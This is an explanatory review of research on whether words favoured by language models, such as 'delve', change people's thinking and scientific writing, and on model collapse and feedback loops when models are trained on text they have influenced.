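If new words changed how people think, picking them up would itself be an influence on thought. Xie and Alanwar review the research on whether they do. Russian has two words for blue, and Russian speakers are quicker to tell those two blues apart. They lose this advantage when they do a verbal task at the same time, so the words seem to help only while people can use them. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others are thinking. Language can therefore affect perception in small ways, but people can do much of their reasoning without it.

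The Russian words also mark a distinction that English speakers can ignore. "Delve" mostly replaces words that mean nearly the same thing, so there is less reason to expect it to change how anyone thinks. People who use the same word may also mean different things by it. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed that others meant the same thing.

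A harder test would use words that do imply a view, such as humanlike descriptions of AI, which critics say mislead the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions with the same content but different wording. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI and who is responsible when it causes harm. The wording made little or no difference to their answers.

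Another 97 people read articles warning of disaster from AI. Their opinions shifted substantially, and they also began to describe AI in more humanlike terms, so a count of humanlike phrases would have risen along with the change of opinion. A text's argument can thus change both opinions and wording, even when wording alone barely affects opinions. But Hou and colleagues had not altered the wording of the warning articles, so participants may simply have copied it. Participants also read the articles in a single session, and Hou and colleagues accept that humanlike language might have an effect over a longer period.

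### What else changed in science

If greater use of the models' words meant greater influence on thinking, the scientific fields whose vocabulary changed most should also show other changes. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of change in about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, covering computer science, mathematics, physics, the health sciences and the life sciences.

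The researchers began with the 20,000 most common English words and reduced them to 14,484 dictionary forms, so that "delves" counts as "delve". For each form, they fitted a line to its yearly frequency and let the slope change after 2022. Use surged for 796 words, including "underscore" and "establish". Another 71, including "delve" and "realm", rose and then dropped, and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". With so many tests, some of these results must be due to chance, but chance alone would not produce four times as many surges as declines.

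The change was largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. In the arXiv papers, the combined share of 20 surging words more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, both in abstracts (from 0.24% to 0.55% of all words) and in the rest of the text (from 0.11% to 0.25%).

Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligibly small because the papers contain tens of millions of different words. That comparison understates the change, since most of those words are extremely rare. They found changes in about 7% of the common words they tested.

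They then applied the same kind of test to other features of the papers. They measured lexical diversity as the average share of different words in a stretch of 50 words. For topic diversity, they picked random pairs of papers from the same field and year and measured the distance between their word frequencies, which is 0 if the two papers use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they share no words. They repeated this using only scientific terms.

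| Feature | Fields with a significant change in trend after 2022 |
|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | None |
| Different words per paper | Computer science (faster growth) |
| Paper length | Health sciences (faster growth), physics (growth stopped) |
| Density of scientific terms | Physics (slower growth) |
| Topic diversity, all words | Health and life sciences (faster decline) |
| Topic diversity, scientific terms | Computer science (slower decline) |
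| References per paper | Health and life sciences (faster growth), computer science (slower growth) |
| Tables per paper | Health and life sciences (faster growth) |
| Figures per paper | Health and life sciences (faster growth), physics (growth stopped) |

Bekkerman and colleagues also looked at the structure of computer-science papers. Between 2015 and 2025, the share with the same five standard sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55%, but this trend was well under way before ChatGPT. The number of authors per paper also mostly followed its earlier trend. One exception was computer science in Asia, where teams began to grow faster.

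Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that most earlier trends continued. This is true of lexical diversity, but 15 of the 45 tests in the table found significant changes, more than the paper's title suggests. Nine of the 15 are in the health and life sciences. The pandemic disrupted publishing in those fields, so their earlier trends are a poor guide to what would have happened without language models. The researchers suggest that biomedical researchers may also have begun using models to find more papers to cite.

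#### Did topics become more alike?

Bekkerman and colleagues attribute most of the faster decline in topic diversity in the health and life sciences to standard passages about licences, ethics and data, rather than to researchers' interests narrowing. Such passages make papers look alike whatever their subject. When the team removed 105 terms typical of these passages from the comparison of scientific terms, neither field showed a significant change. But the list includes "statistical analysis" and "study design", which also describe the research itself, so the filter may have removed some real convergence.

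The filtered results are also uncertain. In the health sciences, a Bayesian test still favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, though it depended on the figures for 2025. In the life sciences, the data could not rule out an extra fall of 0.0044 by 2025, which is more than a quarter of computer science's decline over the decade. Bekkerman and colleagues had only three years of data after 2022, and they acknowledge that they can limit the size of a faster decline but not rule one out.

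Computer science provides the clearest evidence against the strong version. Its vocabulary changed most after 2022, but its topics converged slightly more slowly than before, whereas someone relying on marker words would have expected them to converge faster. The topics had been converging since 2015, as more researchers turned to deep learning, and judged by scientific terms, they were still converging faster than any other field's after 2022.

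#### What an average can miss

Topic diversity captures only part of how scientists think. Two papers on the same drug will use many of the same terms even if one recommends it and the other warns against it. If language models made researchers more cautious in their conclusions, or led them to overlook the same objections, this measure would hardly change. Also, many papers published in 2023 reported projects that researchers had planned before ChatGPT existed.

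A field's average can also hide a change within its specialities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100 specialities of equal size, so only about one random pair of papers in 100 comes from the same speciality. If the average distance between papers within every speciality fell by 0.05, about three times computer science's decline over the decade, the average for the whole field would fall by only 0.0005. The test could not have ruled out a fall of that size in physics.

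The average also combines authors who use models heavily with those who never do. If the first group's topics converged while the second group's became more varied, the two changes could cancel out. The results are good evidence that a field's vocabulary can change a lot without a comparably large change in what it studies, but they don't show whether models have changed the thinking of the people who use them most.

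### How much does one word reveal?

How much a marker word can reveal about a person's beliefs depends on what share of people who changed their opinion started saying the word more often, and what share of everyone else did.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people changed their opinion on some question after using a chatbot. A marker word became more common in the speech of 30% of those 200 people and 25% of the other 800. That makes 60 people who changed their opinion and 200 who did not. If we meet someone who has started using the word, the chance that she changed her opinion is

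60 / (60 + 200) = 23%

Without knowing anything about her speech, we would have said 20%, so the word tells us almost nothing.

Now suppose that the rates are 60% and 10%. The word became more common in the speech of 120 people who changed their opinion and 80 who did not, and the chance is

120 / (120 + 80) = 60%

This second word is far more informative, although fewer people picked it up (200 instead of 260). So we can't judge how good an indicator a word is by how many people start using it.

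The same rates determine how well a count can measure changes of opinion across a whole population. If nobody changed their opinion, 25% of people would pick up the first word, and if everybody did, 30% would. A rise of one percentage point could mean that another fifth of the population had changed its opinion, or that a few more people had picked up the word at work. For the second word, the share would go from 10% to 60%, so an error of one point would matter much less.

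Nobody has measured these rates for "delve" or any other marker word. They would also change over time, because once people learn to avoid a word, even those who follow a chatbot's advice will use it less.

### A study that could test the link

Researchers could measure the rates by extending the long-term study of synonyms outlined earlier, varying the assistant's opinions separately from its words. They would randomly assign which of two sets of synonyms the assistant used, and whether it argued for a policy, argued against it or never mentioned it.

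The synonyms should have nothing to do with the policy, because someone who has just discussed fracking is likely to say "groundwater" more often, whatever she concludes about it. If an unrelated word like "mug" became more common among people whose opinions had changed, the topic could not explain it.

The assistant that never mentions the policy is as important as the slanted ones, because its users would show how often people pick up the words when the chatbot has given them no reason to change their opinion. Adding a slanted assistant that avoids both sets of synonyms would also help, by showing how often people change their opinion without changing the words they use.

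Researchers would record opinions each time they recorded speech, to see which changed first. A word that becomes more common only after people change their minds can't be an early indicator of that change.

Participants should also be randomly assigned different amounts of conversation. More conversation would probably lead people to pick up more words and to change their opinions more. If so, word counts could help researchers compare a group of heavy users with a group of light users. To find out whether word counts also work for individuals, researchers would have to compare people who talked with the same assistant for the same length of time, and see whether those who picked up more of its words also changed their opinions more.

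The number of participants needed depends on how well the marker separates people who changed their opinion from those who didn't. If the marker appears in the writing of 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, fewer than a hundred participants would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 30% and 25%, and a fifth of participants changed their opinion, it would take about 4,000.

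A marker word that tracked people's opinions well might still reveal little about their behaviour. In experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In one experiment, giving people information about an issue was among the most effective ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. A study of marker words would therefore have to measure what people do as well as what they say they believe.

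#### The closest existing experiment

No published study appears to combine all these features. The synonym experiment varied the chatbot's words but did not measure opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* reports opinions in people's posts and in a later survey, but does not track marker words. Even the long-term study that Anderson and colleagues call for would follow people's AI use and word choice, but not their beliefs.

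*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes closest to testing this, with an experiment that measured both wording and values in the same 200 American adults. Participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when his partner would rather stay. After each one, they filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI instead.

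Compared with the readers, people who chatted with the model gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Their advice also contained more words from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. That difference was 5% to 7% of the distinct content words in their advice.

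Both wording and values therefore changed, but how much people reused the model's words did not explain how much their values shifted. This counts against the strong version, at least for individuals, but not decisively, because a study with 150 people in the chat groups would often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.2. The reused words also came from discussing the dilemma, so they were not neutral markers like "mug" and "cup".

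The difference in values had disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants worked through without AI. Rahman and colleagues report the reuse of words only for the second dilemma. If participants were still using the model's words in the third, those words would have outlasted the change in values they were supposed to indicate.

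## What happens when models are trained on language they have influenced?

Developers train new language models partly on text from the web, which now includes a good deal of machine-written text, as well as writing by people who may have picked up some of the models' words. Most research so far concerns the machine-written text and model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy.

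### How models collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes the collapse mainly to sampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one document in 1,000 contains a certain word, and that each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of those documents contains the word, in which case the new model can't learn it or pass it on. Common words are less likely to disappear this way, but if the process runs long enough without outside data, only one possible output remains.

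Errors can also arise because a model is too simple to represent its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or because the training procedure adds biases. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The researchers first trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote the next 64 for each block. The researchers used this text, which was as long as the original dataset, to train the next generation of the model, and then repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting real articles. They wrote more text that the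 first model would have rated as likely, but also some that it would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. They also trained these models for twice as long, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that keeping even a little human text can prevent much of the decline.

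### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a response to an earlier version of this work, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most such experiments discard the old data after each round, whereas in practice new text accumulates alongside it. They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Error on the original kind of story rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

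They explain the difference with a simpler model that fits a straight line to noisy data. Each new batch of synthetic data adds a random error. If the batch replaces the earlier data, the full error carries over each time. If it is added to the earlier data, the *i*th batch makes up 1/*i* of the total, so it adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error.

| Data used to train each new model | Squared error after n models (first model = 1) | After ten models |
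|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | n | 10 |
| Synthetic data only, with a larger batch each time | about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | about 2.9 |
| All earlier data plus the latest batch | at most 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | at most 1.55 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many models follow. The sum for ever larger synthetic batches grows without limit, so more data isn't enough without the original data.

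The proof covers random errors, which partly cancel out. It doesn't cover a consistent tendency, such as a model's overuse of "delve", which shifts the text in the same direction every time. Even with accumulation, the later models in a test with pictures of faces no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses, though they still varied features such as gender.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used as the "original" data in the language test. The later models avoided collapse because their training data always included these stories, even though no human had written them.

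### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues, looking at the same graph, judged that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

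Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation paper, and his colleagues argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers keep old data and filter new data. In the simplest mathematical model, even when new data replaces the old each round, the number of rounds before total collapse grows with the size of the dataset. With the quadrillion or so tokens of public text, total collapse would take trillions of successive language models. Rare cases disappear much sooner, and Schaeffer and his colleagues expect some to be lost, but they consider it an open question how many and how fast.

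Other researchers are less confident that accumulating data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that it only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. If the gap were large enough, that would count as collapse under the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), even though the model's error stays bounded.

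*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided the datasets are large enough. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. So whether accumulation is enough depends on the model and the data, and a proof about simple models can't establish whether it is enough for a commercial chatbot.

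#### Which parts of language go first?

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares a chain of models to a chain of people who each learn a language from the previous person's speech. In theory, such a chain gradually loses the features of the original language and takes on those the learners find easiest.

In one experiment, two open models, each with about seven billion parameters, went through ten generations of 50,000 passages. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and irregular word forms gave way to regular ones in English, German and Turkish. Constructions that depend on context disappeared before purely grammatical ones.

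The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Their score for this rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages in each round didn't prevent the eventual decline, but keeping the best 70% did. Another model chose these passages by testing, for example, whether a reader could answer questions from them. The models were small by current standards and learned only from machine text, but the result suggests that careful selection can preserve some of what is otherwise lost over repeated rounds of training.

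### If human language has changed too

According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the two standard remedies are to keep the old data and to add fresh human data in every round of training. Yakura and colleagues raise a problem with the fresh data. Human language was supposed to keep models stable because it didn't depend on them, but if people absorb the models' habits, new human text is no longer independent.

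Most theories of collapse leave this out. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round *t* as

D(t) = (1 − λ) × D₀ + λ × P(t)

where P(t) is the model's output, λ is its share of the training data and D₀ is human text. D₀ is the same in every round. Yakura and colleagues' argument amounts to replacing it with a human language that changes over time, partly because of P(t).

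The objection doesn't apply to the first remedy, because text stored before ChatGPT's release can't change. The change in new speech also looks modest so far, and people haven't stopped using the words that ChatGPT avoids. Human text can become less independent of models without becoming less varied, and only a loss of variety would make it less useful against model collapse.

#### A worked example

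Even a small influence could matter if it grew with each generation of models. In this example, all the values are invented:

- h(t) is the share of human documents in generation t that contain a certain word. It starts at 0.1%.
- s is the share of machine-written documents in the training data.
- d(t) is the share of all training documents that contain the word.
- k is the number by which tuning multiplies the word's odds. Here k is 20.
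- m(t) is the share of the finished model's documents that contain the word.
- a is the share of human documents that follow the model's usage in each generation. Here a is 2%.

Each generation has three steps. Developers collect training data from people and the previous model, tuning raises the odds of the word, and some people then follow the new model:

d(t) = (1 − s) × h(t) + s × m(t − 1)

m(t) / (1 − m(t)) = k × d(t) / (1 − d(t))

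h(t + 1) = (1 − a) × h(t) + a × m(t)

The first model learns only from human documents because there is no earlier model. The odds that one of its documents contains the word are 20 × 0.001 / 0.999, so about 1.96% of its documents contain it. If 2% of human documents now follow the model's rate and the rest stay at 0.1%, the share of human documents containing the word becomes 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1.96%, or about 0.14%.

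| Case | h(0) | h(1) | h(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machine text filtered out (s = 0) | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 30% machine text (s = 0.3) | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.38% |
| No tuning preference (k = 1), with or without machine text | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Filtering out machine text slows the rise but doesn't stop it, because the second model still learns from people who have already learned from the first. With 30% machine text, the second model uses the word in about 12% of its documents instead of 2.7%, so the people it influences change their usage more. If tuning doesn't favor the word, the model uses it as often as its training text does, and usage doesn't change.

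The example is simplified in several ways. It has no sampling error, so the word can't die out by chance as it can in model collapse. It has one model, while people use several that differ in vocabulary and style. It also assumes that everyone follows the model at the same rate, that nobody avoids the word, and that the developers never change k. The last assumption can't hold indefinitely, because if k stayed at 20, the word would eventually appear in every document.

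The result also depends on the assumption that tuning multiplies the odds of using the word. Tuning might instead push the word to a fixed level, whatever its frequency in the training data. If every model used it in 1.96% of documents, human use would reach 0.17% at the third value, with or without machine text in the training data, and would never exceed 1.96%, so the influence would spread without compounding. The evidence that tuning causes word preferences doesn't show which assumption is more accurate.

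### Has any word completed the loop?

The loop in the example works only if people pick up a word from a model, their text enters the training data of a later model, and that model uses the word more as a result. Yakura and colleagues have good evidence that people pick up the words, but they didn't trace those words into later models. The experiments by Shumailov, Gerstgrasser and Guo and their colleagues pass text from model to model with no people in between. Juzek suggests that training on AI-influenced text may amplify the models' habits, but his study of news doesn't test this.

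A word can evidently become more common in the available text without becoming more common in the next model's output. This seems to have happened with "delve", the best-documented candidate for a feedback effect. Its use in scientific papers soared in 2023 and early 2024, and models released later probably learned from some of those papers. Yet GPT-5 removes "delve" from text slightly more often than it adds it. OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so we can't tell whether the model first learned to use the word more and tuning then reversed that.

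In the worked example, developers could stop the rise by lowering k, but this would hardly undo it. If k fell from 20 to 0.7, the figure for GPT-5 on arXiv abstracts, and all machine text were filtered out, human use would fall by only about 0.6% of its value per generation, taking more than 100 generations to return from 0.19% to 0.10%. In podcasts, however, use of "delve" fell back within about two years, probably because many speakers began to avoid it. Growth is therefore not inevitable, at least for words that people recognise as a model's, but less noticeable habits may last longer.

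Ratings could also affect which words later models use, even if none of the raters' own writing enters the training data. During preference tuning, raters who have grown used to a word might rate responses containing it higher, or lower once the word sounds machine-written to them.

A direct test would train two base models on the same data, except that one would get transcripts of unscripted speech from before ChatGPT and the other would get recent ones. Researchers would compare the models' word use before and after the same tuning. If the newer speech made a word more frequent before tuning, they would have observed people passing the word back to models. If tuning then widened the gap between the models, that would support the idea that the influence compounds. The differences could be small. Anderson and colleagues found two rates of "delve" in podcasts, about 2.9 and 4.3 uses per million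 words, and researchers would need tens of millions of words from each model to detect a difference of that size.

### One source with many listeners

The simulation that Yakura and colleagues used to illustrate second-hand influence also shows how a single source could change a whole population's word choice. At the start, 10% of the 2,000 speakers prefer one of two synonyms. Speakers usually copy a neighbour, but once in every 200 turns a speaker chooses at random instead, with a 10% chance of picking that word. This keeps the population from settling permanently on either word.

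After 100 rounds, the researchers add the chatbot-like source, a "hub" that always uses the less common word and reaches between 10 and 200 speakers. For comparison, they run the same simulation with a single speaker who also always uses that word but has the usual six neighbours. Averaged over 50 runs, the hub moves the population much further towards the less common word.

The hub's advantage comes from its reach. Someone who can hear it has about seven sources to copy and chooses the hub about one time in seven, so it is no more persuasive than anyone else. With 200 listeners, speakers copy the hub directly about 29 times as often as they copy the stubborn speaker, but with ten listeners, only about 1.4 times as often. The advantage therefore follows largely from the simulation's assumptions.

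Real chatbots also differ from the hub. Blevins found that they adopt their users' words more than users adopt theirs. A chatbot's preferences also change from version to version, and competing models have different preferences, whose effects could partly cancel out.

Yakura and colleagues are nevertheless concerned that a few companies now have this kind of reach. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, millions of people talked mostly to a single model, GPT-3.5, and researchers could measure its habits in podcasts. People now use more models. But if the main providers trained on similar data and rewarded similar answers, people could switch between them without encountering much more variety. The companies could have this influence without intending to, as appears to have happened with the spread of "delve".

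*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) criticises earlier analyses of collapse for following a single chain, in which each model is trained on the output of the one before. In practice, thousands of models draw on shared collections of text and add to them, so one model's habits can reach another company's model without any person picking them up.

### Old text, filters and watermarks

Text from before November 2022 provides the clearest baseline, so Juzek, like Yakura and colleagues, measured the models' word preferences against it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the idea of setting human data aside for future training but say the leading developers have already collected it. Independent researchers may not have access to those collections.

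Old text isn't entirely free of machine influence. Juzek cites a 2020 study in which algorithmic suggestions made people's writing more predictable. Old transcripts can also be unreliable. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. Researchers can transcribe the audio again only if the recordings still exist.

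A fixed collection of text also goes out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) points out that models can fail because the world has changed since the text was written, as well as because they lose information in copying. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would contain nothing about later events or new words, so developers need people to keep writing. The paper asks who will produce this new text, what it will cost them and whether AI systems will leave them a reason to do it.

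Developers can try to keep machine text out of new training data. Xie and Hu describe proposals to do this with watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognise it later. But if someone picks up "delve" from a watermarked paragraph and uses it in her own essay, the essay carries no watermark. Even a perfect filter would keep it, because a person wrote it.

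A stricter filter could remove every text that sounds like a model, but it would also remove work by people who have always written that way, and it could not distinguish them from people who recently picked up the style. Removing every document with a marker word would make the word artificially rare and discard everything else in those documents. Developers who only want to stop a model from overusing a word can correct the preference during tuning and keep the text.

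Records of where a text came from have a similar limit. A signed statement or a recording of someone typing could show that she wrote an essay without a model's help, but not where she learned her words.

### What linguists lose

Most linguistic research has focused on written language, as Anderson and colleagues note, so uncertainty about whether a person or a model chose the words in recent texts affects much of the field. Studying unscripted speech removes most of that uncertainty, but speakers may still have picked up their words from a model.

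Speech influenced by language models is still human speech, and linguists can study it as they study the effects of printing or television. But they can no longer assume that a new recording shows how people would have talked without language models. For that they need older material, which is much scarcer for some languages than for others. Of the 34 languages in Juzek's study, only ten had news data going back to 2012. For the other 24, linguists can't use that collection to tell whether a word was already becoming more common in the decade before ChatGPT.
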